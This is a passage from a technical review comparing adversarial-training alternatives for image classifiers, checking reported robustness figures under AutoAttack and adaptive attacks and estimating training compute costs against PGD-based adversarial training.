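| PGD-7 training | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Free training | 43.66 | 41.64 | 43.44 | 51.95 | 41.47 |
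| Level-set training | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Replacement for the softmax loss | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| JARN | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |

For PGD-7 training, the three attacks that use gradients agree to within half a point and Square Attack is about 9 points weaker, which is roughly what one would expect without gradient masking. By contrast, the network with the replacement loss looks almost invulnerable to APGD with the usual loss but has no robustness.

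K-winners-take-all shows why AutoAttack includes Square Attack, a random search that doesn't use gradients. This defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the output jumps as the pixels change, and the gradient doesn't capture these jumps. FAB did not lower the defence's accuracy, and Square Attack lowered it 12 points further than the best gradient-based attack. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack twice as many attempts and ten restarts, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0 percent, so the standard AutoAttack figure of 18.50 percent was still much too high.

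### From PGD-20 to AutoAttack

The next table shows the robust accuracy of several methods on CIFAR-10, in percent, from weaker to stronger attacks. The PGD-100 figures for PGD-7, free training, TRADES and JARN come from Croce and Hein, who ran the attack with five restarts. The other figures come from the methods' developers or from Sarkar and colleagues.

| Training | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
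|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 45.90 | 44.83 | 44.04 |
| Free | 46.82 | 44.45 | 41.47 |
| TRADES | 56.61 | 55.24 | 53.08 |
| ATES | 55.06 | – | 50.72 |
| JARN | 15.5 | 1.89 | 0.26 |
| IGAM, resized images | 45.1 | 43.0 | – |
| MixACM | – | 56.7 | 53.9 |
| Teacher-guided, both phases | 59.59 | 58.04 | 54.71 |

The teacher-guided student's accuracy is 4.9 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20. The drop is 5.4 points for free training, 4.3 for ATES and 3.5 for TRADES. These last three methods train on adversarial examples, so a drop of this size isn't a sign of gradient masking. PGD-7 training loses only 1.9 points, so the student's lead over it is smaller under AutoAttack. From PGD-100 to AutoAttack, the student loses 3.3 points and MixACM's student loses 2.8.

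These differences are only approximate, because the figures in a row often come from different networks. In free training, for example, the network with 46.82 percent accuracy under PGD-20 had 85.96 percent clean accuracy, while the one that Croce and Hein attacked had 86.11 percent.

Friendly adversarial training is the most obvious case, because Sarkar and colleagues list a higher accuracy for it under AutoAttack than under PGD-20. Their row gives a clean accuracy of 87.00 percent, but in a public ranking of defences, the AutoAttack accuracy of 53.51 percent belongs to a network with a clean accuracy of 84.52 percent. This confirms that the row combines two networks. The row therefore can't be used to measure how much friendly training's accuracy drops from PGD-20 to AutoAttack, and the true drop could be as large as any other method's.

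TRADES has a milder version of the same problem. Its accuracy in the table is 51.98 percent under the C&W attack and 53.08 percent under AutoAttack, though AutoAttack is the stronger attack and should give the lower accuracy.

### JARN's collapse

The same table contains a more serious mix-up. It has a row for JARN-AT1, the version of JARN that adds a one-step attack, with 15.50 percent accuracy under PGD-20 and 0.26 under AutoAttack. The original results of Chan and colleagues are different:

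| Source and version | Clean | FGSM | PGD-5 | PGD-10 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, plain JARN | 93.9 | 67.2 | 50.0 | 27.6 | 15.5 |
| Chan and colleagues, JARN-AT1 | 84.8 | 65.7 | 60.1 | 51.8 | 46.7 |
| Sarkar and colleagues, "JARN-AT1" | 84.80 | 67.20 | 50.00 | 27.60 | 15.50 |

The row combines the clean accuracy of JARN-AT1, the version trained with one-step attacks, with the robust accuracies of plain JARN. The AutoAttack accuracy of 0.26 percent also belongs to plain JARN. Croce and Hein retrained the network with the developers' code and measured 93.79 percent clean accuracy, which fits plain JARN but not JARN-AT1. The 0.26 percent is therefore not a measure of JARN-AT1's robustness, and the mistake makes this rival method look far worse than it was.

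Plain JARN did collapse, though. The original test overstated JARN's robustness mainly because it stopped too early, not because of gradient masking. Ordinary PGD with 100 steps and five restarts was enough to cut accuracy to 1.89 percent. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, left it at 71.43 percent, so the gradients were helping the attacker a great deal.

Chan and colleagues had checked JARN for gradient masking. They plotted the loss around an image and found it much less steep than in an ordinary network. They also attacked JARN with examples made for other networks, which should do less damage than a direct attack unless the gradients are masked. JARN's accuracy was 76.7 percent on examples made for a PGD-7 network and 17.4 percent on examples made for a second JARN network. JARN passed this test because both figures are above its 15.5 percent accuracy under direct attack.

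Still, the 17.4 percent should have been a warning, because an attacker with full access to the network did only 2 points better than one who had never seen it. For JARN-AT1 the gap was almost 13 points. In hindsight, the direct attack on plain JARN was much weaker than it could have been. The check only compares two attacks, so it can't detect when both are too weak.

Image-like gradients by themselves therefore gave JARN practically no protection at 8/255. This is much worse than the 23.97 percent that Ganz and colleagues got with diffusion targets on a smaller network. JARN's own CIFAR-10 results no longer support the idea behind the method, though the idea isn't refuted. Its SVHN accuracies were measured with the same 20-step attack, so they are equally suspect.

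### The evidence for the teacher-guided student

Sarkar and colleagues ran longer attacks. Accuracy was 59.59 percent with 20 steps, 58.50 with 50, 58.22 with 70 and 58.04 with 100. The decline slows as steps are added and totals 1.6 points, whereas JARN lost 12 points between 10 and 20 steps. Accuracy also falls steadily from FGSM to PGD-20, as expected.

Sarkar and colleagues' check with random restarts is less convincing. They report that restarts changed accuracy by about 0.02 percentage points in either direction, or two of the 10,000 test images. Restarts should never raise accuracy, because an image counts as broken if any attempt succeeds. They also usually lower it by more than two images. In Croce and Hein's tests, going from one run of APGD to five broke another 19 images for the PGD-7 network, 20 for TRADES and 36 for free training. Perhaps Sarkar and colleagues compared separate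 runs instead of combining them.

The student's accuracy under C&W is also strangely high, at 61.83 percent, which is 2 points more than under PGD-20 and 7 more than under AutoAttack. In the same table, C&W lowers the accuracy of TRADES, AWP and MART more than PGD-20 does. AutoAttack uses the DLR loss, which is similar to the C&W loss, so a well-tuned C&W attack should have come closer to the AutoAttack figure. Either the attack had poor settings or the student's loss surface made it less effective.

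That leaves AutoAttack as the only strong test, and the student's 54.71 percent accuracy under it is good evidence that it is considerably more robust than the original PGD-7 network. Separate scores for AutoAttack's four attacks would strengthen that evidence. Square Attack's score would be especially useful because it directly tests whether phase 2 makes the background useless to an attacker, as intended. Square Attack changes whole patches of background by the maximum allowed amount, whether or not the gradient there is zero.

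Sarkar and colleagues also report AutoAttack results only for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, their strongest reported attack is PGD-20. If AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 4.9 points, as it did on CIFAR-10, the student would be left with about 23 percent.

### Checks on the gradient penalty

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues checked their gradient penalty much more thoroughly by working through the checklist of Carlini and colleagues. The table compares their results with those for the other two methods.

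| Check | Plain JARN | Teacher-guided student | Gradient penalty on Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attack steps | Accuracy still falling at 20 steps | 1.6 points lower at 100 steps than at 20 | 0.02 percent more images broken with twice the steps |
| Attack made for another network | Barely weaker than a direct attack | Not reported | Weaker than a direct attack |
| Growing budget | Not reported | Not reported | Accuracy falls smoothly towards zero |
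| AutoAttack | 0.26% at 8/255 | 54.71% at 8/255 | 51.58% at 4/255 |

The gradient penalty passes all of these checks, so its 51.58 percent robust accuracy is one of the more trustworthy results for an attack-free method. The checks matter more here than for PGD training because a penalty on gradient size is the kind of training one would most expect to cause gradient masking. The result is also less surprising than the teacher-guided one because it is lower than adversarial training's, whereas the teacher-guided result is higher.

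Curvature regularisation, which penalises how quickly the gradient changes, also held up reasonably well. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported 41.4 percent robust accuracy for their larger CIFAR-10 network, and AutoAttack lowered this to 38.50 percent. That is 5.5 points below PGD-7 training, so calling the two "on par" slightly overstates the method's robustness.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

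AutoAttack runs the same set of attacks on every network, so a defence can have a weakness that none of them exploits. Croce and Hein therefore present it as a minimum test. In an adaptive attack, the attacker works out how a particular defence stops ordinary attacks and builds one that gets around it.

The best-known argument for adapting attacks to each defence is *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020). Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined from leading conferences, although the original papers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single technique worked on all thirteen. Yao, Bielik and colleagues later partly automated the design of such attacks with a program that assembles them from reusable building blocks. It outperformed AutoAttack across 24 defences.

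RobustBench, a public ranking of defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, also records lower figures when another attack finds them. *Initial Query*, a test prompt on Nicholas Carlini's website, contains a 2024 copy of its CIFAR-10 ranking with 95 entries. Three cases give an idea of what a fixed attack can miss:

- K-winners-take-all has 18.50 percent under AutoAttack and 7.40 under a longer version. An adaptive attack left a different network with the same defence at 0.16 percent.
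- A network that adds a differential-equation layer to an adversarially trained one has 71.28 percent under AutoAttack. Adding examples made for the original network lowered this to 64.20.
- MeanSparse, which adds an operation that thins out the activations of an adversarially trained network, falls from 75.28 to 73.10 percent when the attack replaces that operation with a smoother one while computing gradients.

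The closest parallel to the teacher-guided student is the network with the extra layer, whose robustness came from another network. Attacking that other network revealed a weakness that a direct attack had missed. The student learns to copy its teacher's gradients, so adversarial examples made for the teacher may well transfer to it. Anyone who has both networks could easily test this.

Attacks could also be adapted to how the student learns. Training shapes the student's gradient at clean images, so an attack could start near the edge of the budget and average the gradient over several nearby points. It could also search the background pixels separately, since phase 2 trains the student to give them no weight in its gradient. AutoAttack already does some of this, because its DLR and FAB parts use differences between class scores rather than the loss that phase 2 trains. A collapse like JARN's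 therefore seems unlikely, but a further loss of several points, as with the differential-equation network, wouldn't be surprising.

### Independent tests

JARN is 93rd of the 95 entries in the 2024 ranking, just above a network with 0.00 percent robust accuracy and an undefended one. The ranking has no independent figures for the teacher-guided method, IGAM or MixACM. Their absence isn't a sign of failure, because RobustBench can only test networks whose weights are available. Of the three, IGAM most needs a stronger test. Chan, Tay and Ong published it before AutoAttack existed, their longest attack was PGD-100, and lengthening the attack greatly lowered the accuracy of one of their student networks.

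An outside test of the teacher-guided student would be valuable because its combination of 90.63 percent clean accuracy and 54.71 percent robust accuracy is so unusual. Croce and Hein's main CIFAR-10 test at 8/255 included six networks with more than 90 percent clean accuracy. Their developers had reported robust accuracies of up to 68.7 percent, but all six scored below 37 percent in the test. In the 2024 ranking, no network trained without extra images, real or synthetic, has both 90 percent clean accuracy and more than 36.45 percent accuracy under AutoAttack.

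The reported accuracies are possible, since an adversarially trained network in the ranking reaches 88.71 percent clean accuracy and 57.81 percent under AutoAttack without extra images. MixACM's student also comes very close to the teacher-guided one on both measures. Two groups got these similar results by training a network to copy a robust teacher on clean images, which makes each result more believable. However, both groups ran AutoAttack on their own networks, and Sarkar and colleagues' table has enough transcription errors that someone else should repeat the measurement.

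## How do the methods compare with adversarial training once every cost is counted?

Even if an independent test confirms the teacher-guided student's accuracy, the method still has to take less computation than adversarial training, or produce a better network with the same amount. Training the student alone takes a fifth as long as adversarial training, but training the first student and its teacher takes longer than adversarial training. Adversarial training has also improved greatly since 2021, largely because researchers have used far more computation for it.

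### The claim of 10 to 20 percent

Sarkar and colleagues timed both methods on CIFAR-10 with the same wide network, on a server with three GTX 1080 Ti graphics cards. The student took 6 hours, which is 20 percent of the 30 hours adversarial training took and the upper end of the range they claim.

The paper words the claim in two incompatible ways. According to the introduction and conclusion, the method takes 10 to 20 percent of the time of adversarial training, which would be 3 to 6 hours. The abstract instead describes "a little extra effort (10-20%)" over existing methods, which would be 33 to 36 hours. The timings support the introduction if only the student's 6 hours are counted, but they fit the abstract if the teacher's 30 hours are included.

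The student also needs more memory, about 11 GB compared with 7 GB for adversarial training at the same batch size. PGD can discard the intermediate results of each attack step before starting the next, but a method that differentiates a gradient has to keep them. GradAlign has the same problem. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 benchmark, it used 2.01 GB, compared with 1.39 GB for PGD training. The student nearly fills one of the cards with a batch of only 32 images. Adversarial training leaves room for larger batches, which usually let a card process more images per second.

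One-step training normally needs no more memory than PGD training. One exception is FGSM-PGI, which starts each attack from perturbations saved earlier in training. It used 18.57 GB on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 4.56 GB for PGD training. Storing one perturbation for each of the 100,000 training images takes about 5 GB alone.

### The cost of the teacher

The student that reached 54.71 percent accuracy under AutoAttack had a teacher trained with PGD-7 on CIFAR-10. If training that teacher took 30 hours, as the baseline did, then training the teacher and n students takes 30 + 6n hours, compared with 30n hours for training n networks adversarially.

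| Networks | Teacher and students (hours) | Adversarial training (hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 30 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 42 | 60 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 60 | 150 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 90 | 300 | 0.30 |

The method saves time from the second student on. Training n students with one teacher takes 0.2 + 1/n times as long as adversarially training each of them, so the ratio gets close to the advertised 20 percent only when many students share a teacher. Few people need ten robust networks for the same dataset, but students can differ in architecture, and every trial run in a search for good settings also counts as a student.

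The teacher adds no training compute if someone else has already trained it. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) offers robust networks that anyone can load with a line of code. Its lists include 75 networks for CIFAR-10 with the usual per-pixel budget, 38 for CIFAR-100 and 29 for ImageNet.

But anyone who can download a teacher can also use it directly. One of the CIFAR-10 networks, slightly smaller than the student's, has 92.44 percent clean accuracy and 67.31 percent under AutoAttack, well above the student on both measures. A student is then useful mainly to someone who needs a different architecture. On a new dataset, such as a hospital's own scans, there is no ready-made teacher, so the 30 hours must be counted.

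The remaining option is a teacher from another dataset. On CIFAR-10, this removed almost all of the method's lead over PGD-7 training. The result on CIFAR-100 is more encouraging, where a student whose teacher came from CIFAR-10 had 24.06 percent accuracy under PGD-20, about the same as PGD-7 training, and 74.6 percent clean accuracy, 14 points more. If that result held under AutoAttack, it would be the best argument for the method, because the teacher can be obtained without extra training. Accuracy was still falling by 2 points between 10 and 20 attack steps, so true robust accuracy is probably lower.

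### Do the passes explain a fivefold saving?

The following count is a calculation from the published procedure, not a measurement. It ignores the discriminators, which it assumes are small.

In phase 1, the student needs 5 passes per batch, as with a gradient penalty, and the teacher needs 2 to produce its map. Phase 2 keeps the phase 1 losses and adds a second student gradient. The student then needs 8 passes: one forward pass, three for each of the two gradients (one to compute it and two to differentiate it), and one backward pass for the classification loss.

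| Training | Student passes | Teacher passes | Epochs | Passes × epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 5 | 2 | 100 | 700 |
| Phase 2 | 8 | 2 | 75 | 750 |
| Both phases | – | – | 175 | 1,450 |
| PGD-7 | 16 | – | 100 | 1,600 |
| PGD-7 | 16 | – | 175 | 2,800 |

For the same number of epochs, the student therefore takes about 52 percent of the computation of PGD-7 training. Compared with 100 epochs of PGD-7, the length of the runs in Pan and Yao's benchmark, however, it saves less than 10 percent. IGAM's measured times support this way of counting, since they were close to the times predicted from its passes.

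The passes alone would account for a fivefold saving only if the baseline ran for about 450 epochs. Sarkar and colleagues don't say how many epochs their 30-hour figure covers.

A rough estimate of the computation makes even that explanation doubtful. One pass of this network takes about 13 billion operations per image, and three GTX 1080 Ti cards can do at most about 33 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the student's 175 epochs would take nearly 8 hours and 450 epochs of PGD-7 would take 39 hours. Both are longer than the reported times, and real training rarely reaches a card's peak speed. These aren't strict minimums, because some software reduces the number of multiplications in convolutions, but the reported 6 hours are still hard to reconcile with the published settings. Half the time of adversarial training seems a safer estimate than a fifth. The method would then break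 even at two students and save time only with three or more.

### Tuning and failed runs

Comparing single runs also leaves out the search for good settings. Teymourian and colleagues argue that many fast methods require a lot of hidden tuning, often because users have to find settings that prevent catastrophic overfitting.

The teacher-guided method also involves a search for a good setting. Sarkar and colleagues tried five weights for the squared distance between gradients in phase 2. If all five runs start from the same phase 1 student, the search takes 700 + 5 × 750 = 4,450 units in the table above, about three times as many as training with a single weight. The best weight was 20 on CIFAR-10 but 15 on CIFAR-100, so a user with a new dataset would probably have to repeat the search. Adversarial training has settings too, but its standard ones are well established.

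Of the one-step methods, SORA addresses this problem most directly, since Teymourian and colleagues used the same settings everywhere. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA reached 57.26 percent clean accuracy and 18.56 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. N-FGSM, also without special tuning, reached 49.38 and 15.52 percent.

Unreliable training also adds time when runs have to be repeated. In Pan and Yao's three CIFAR-10 runs of FGSM with a random start, AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.3 points, compared with 0.15 for both LIET and PGD training with weight averaging. Someone who has to run FGSM three times to get one good network uses about four fifths of the time that PGD training takes.

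### All the methods in one table

The table gives accuracies in percent. The budget is 8/255, or 4/255 on ImageNet. The costs leave out teachers and image generators. An asterisk marks a cost calculated from passes per batch; the others come from measured times. "WRN" stands for wide ResNet.

| Training | Attack steps | Teacher | Cost | Clean | AutoAttack | Data and network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
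| PGD-7 | 7 | No | 1 | 87.3 | 44.0 | CIFAR-10, WRN |
| Free, m = 8 | 1 per update | No | 0.14 of PGD-7 | 86.1 | 41.5 | CIFAR-10, WRN |
| Friendly | Stops early | No | – | 84.5 | 53.5 | CIFAR-10, WRN |
| ATES | Stops early | No | – | 86.8 | 50.7 | CIFAR-10, WRN |
| JARN | None | No | – | 93.8 | 0.3 | CIFAR-10, WRN |
| IGAM | None | Other dataset | 0.43 of PGD-7 | 88.7 | – | CIFAR-10, WRN |
| MixACM | None | Same dataset | 0.19 of PGD-7* | 90.8 | 53.9 | CIFAR-10, WRN |
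| Teacher-guided | None | Same dataset | 0.20 of PGD-7 | 90.6 | 54.7 | CIFAR-10, WRN |
| PGD, averaged weights | Several | No | 1 | 82.4 | 50.5 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
| FGSM, random start | 1 | No | 0.27 of averaged PGD | 77.7 | 43.1 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
| N-FGSM | 1 | No | 0.28 of averaged PGD | 78.6 | 47.8 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
| LIET | 1 | No | 0.37 of averaged PGD | 80.7 | 50.0 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
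| GradAlign | 1 | No | 0.80 of averaged PGD | 79.4 | 48.0 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
| Gradient penalty | None | No | 0.63 of PGD-3* | 77.7 | 39.6 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 variant |
| Diffusion targets | None | Image generator | 1.31 of PGD-7* | 78.6 | 24.0 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
| SORA | 1 | No | 0.18 of PGD-10* | 84.9 | 35.5 | PathMNIST, ResNet-18 variant |
| PGD-3 | 3 | No | 1 | 77.2 | 56.1 | ImageNet, Swin-B |
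| Gradient penalty | None | No | 0.63 of PGD-3 | 77.8 | 51.6 | ImageNet, Swin-B |
| Edge alignment | None | No | 0.63 of PGD-3* | 76.8 | 35.0 | ImageNet, Swin-B |

The AutoAttack column is not a sound basis for ranking these methods. The ImageNet rows use a smaller perturbation budget than the CIFAR-10 rows but have a hundred times as many classes. Even within CIFAR-10, the network can affect the score more than the method does. RobustBench lists three networks from one 2021 paper on training with generated images, and they score 58.50, 63.38 and 66.10 percent in order of size. That 7.6-point range is wider than the gap between FGSM with a random start and averaged PGD.

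The cost column can mislead in similar ways. It lists free training at 0.14 of PGD-7, but in Pan and Yao's benchmark, where every method trains for 100 epochs, free training takes 0.28 of the time of averaged PGD. Pan and Yao call this problem a crisis of comparability and blame differences in architecture, training recipe and extra data. Only the five rows from their benchmark, from averaged PGD to GradAlign, compare different methods under fully equal conditions. The two teacher-based methods have the best results in the wide-network group, but nobody has tested either of them under such conditions.

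### Adversarial training since 2021

PGD-7's 44 percent score on CIFAR-10 comes from a 2017 network and was already a poor guide to adversarial training when Sarkar and colleagues used it. The table compares that network with some of those in RobustBench. The numbers in a network's name give its depth and its width relative to a standard ResNet.

| Year | Network | Training images | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
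|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WRN-32-10 | CIFAR-10 | 87.3 | 44.0 |
| 2020 | WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 85.3 | 57.1 |
| 2020 | WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-10 and extra images | 91.1 | 65.9 |
| 2023 | WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-10 and 50 million synthetic images | 93.3 | 70.7 |
| 2024 | WRN-94-16 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.7 | 73.7 |

By October 2020, adversarial training without extra images had already passed the student's robust accuracy of 54.7 percent, though with a much larger network and lower clean accuracy. Adding extra images to the same network's training raised robust accuracy by nearly 9 points and clean accuracy by 6. More training data therefore considerably reduces the loss of clean accuracy, one of the main reasons for seeking alternatives. The 2024 network beats the student by 19 points under AutoAttack and 3 points on clean images.

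Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained that network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They still used a 10-step attack, so by their count each update took nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Training took more than 10²¹ operations. The student's reported run used three GTX 1080 Ti cards for 6 hours, which could do about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations at peak speed, so the record took over a thousand times as much computation.

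To find out what this spending buys, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They fitted the loss to a formula, which for perfect synthetic images is

L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. Poorer images raise both B and E, so adding more of them can't fully make up for their poor quality. Image quality also affects how best to divide extra computation between a larger network and more images. With one of the better image generators, the best use of ten times the computation is a network about 3.6 times as large and 2.7 times as many images. With the worst generator, it is a network 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as many images, because additional bad images help less.

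Earlier record holders had used computation inefficiently. Bartoldson and colleagues followed the formula and beat the previous record with 20 percent less computation in training and 70 percent less each time the network classifies an image. The second saving may matter more to someone who trains a network once and uses it for years.

The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90 percent. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors. In a small test, people also labelled no more than about 90 percent of the attacked images correctly, because some attacks had changed an image so much that its original label no longer fitted. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, 2024) also found that extra computation helps adversarial training less than standard training, and that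 some leading results are hard to reproduce exactly.

In their 2026 paper, Pan and Yao still describe the leading networks as dependent on hundreds of millions of generated images. They warn that this much synthetic data may include images very similar to those in the test set, which would make the networks look more robust than they are. The concern is reasonable for the highest scores, but it doesn't apply to the 57.1 percent reached without extra images.

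### ImageNet and cheap pre-training

On ImageNet, the best network in RobustBench's downloadable collection has 78.62 percent clean accuracy and 59.68 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The collection also includes two networks that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained with the gradient penalty. The larger, a Swin-L, has 53.82 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, about 6 points below the best network. Its clean accuracy of 79.36 percent is the highest of any single network in the collection, exceeded only by a combination of two networks. These figures make it the most competitive attack-free result on a large dataset.

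Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, went much further with adversarial training. Their method, AdvXL, trained a vision transformer with a billion weights on more than a billion images and reached 71.0 percent under AutoAttack, over 11 points above the previous record. Most of that training used a one-step attack:

1. In a long first stage, the network trains on images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels, with a single attack step.
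2. In a short second stage, it trains on images of 224 by 224 pixels, with three attack steps.

Tests on a smaller transformer show why this works. When followed by three-step fine-tuning, pre-training with one attack step and pre-training with three both led to 52.5 percent accuracy under PGD-20, but the three-step pre-training took twice the computation. Leaving out the fine-tuning lowered accuracy to 39.3 percent. Using full-sized images in pre-training raised accuracy to 54.5 percent but quadrupled the computation for that stage.

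In those tests, the first stage lasted 200 epochs and the second 20. A small image needs about a quarter of the computation of a full-sized one, so the first stage takes 200 × 4 × ¼ = 200 units of computation and the second takes 20 × 8 = 160. Running all 220 epochs with PGD-3 on full-sized images would take 1,760. By this calculation, the two stages together need about 20 percent of the computation of full-sized PGD-3 training, the same share that Sarkar and colleagues claim, but without a teacher. They still use the multi-step attack, but only for the last 20 epochs.

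### Choosing a method for a fixed budget

For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, downloading a robust network is usually the sensible choice, because none of the low-compute methods in this comparison produces a better one. RobustBench also has smaller networks for limited hardware, including a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 with 87.35 percent clean accuracy and 58.50 percent accuracy under AutoAttack.

Someone who needs a particular architecture for one of these datasets could train it as a student of a downloaded network. MixACM looks like a better first choice than the teacher-guided method because its reported accuracy is almost the same and it needs 3 passes per batch instead of 7 to 10. A very small or shallow student is a bad candidate, since such students lost most of their robustness with MixACM.

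With a new dataset and a small budget, one-step training is the best choice. If PGD-7 takes 30 hours, a one-step method with the same number of epochs takes about 7.5 hours, estimated from the number of passes. The evidence on ordinary photographs is strongest for LIET and N-FGSM. SORA is safer on data such as tissue images, where N-FGSM collapsed, and PGD-2 is worth trying on such data if the budget allows a second attack step. The user should check accuracy under PGD-10 throughout training.

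Someone who has the full 30 hours to train on a new dataset should first train with PGD and average the weights. Averaging added 6 points of robust accuracy in Pan and Yao's tests and took about 1 percent more time. Training a student of that network would then take another 6 to 15 hours. If the published gains carried over, the student would be several points more accurate on both clean and attacked images. No outside group has confirmed those gains, but the risk is fairly small because the user keeps the robust teacher if the student turns out worse.

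For large images, a two-stage schedule like AdvXL's is the better option if the user has to train from scratch. The gradient penalty suits someone who starts from an accurate vision transformer and can accept 4 or 5 points less robustness in exchange for a shorter run. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that a full 100-epoch training run on Swin-B still takes about a week on eight V100 graphics processors.
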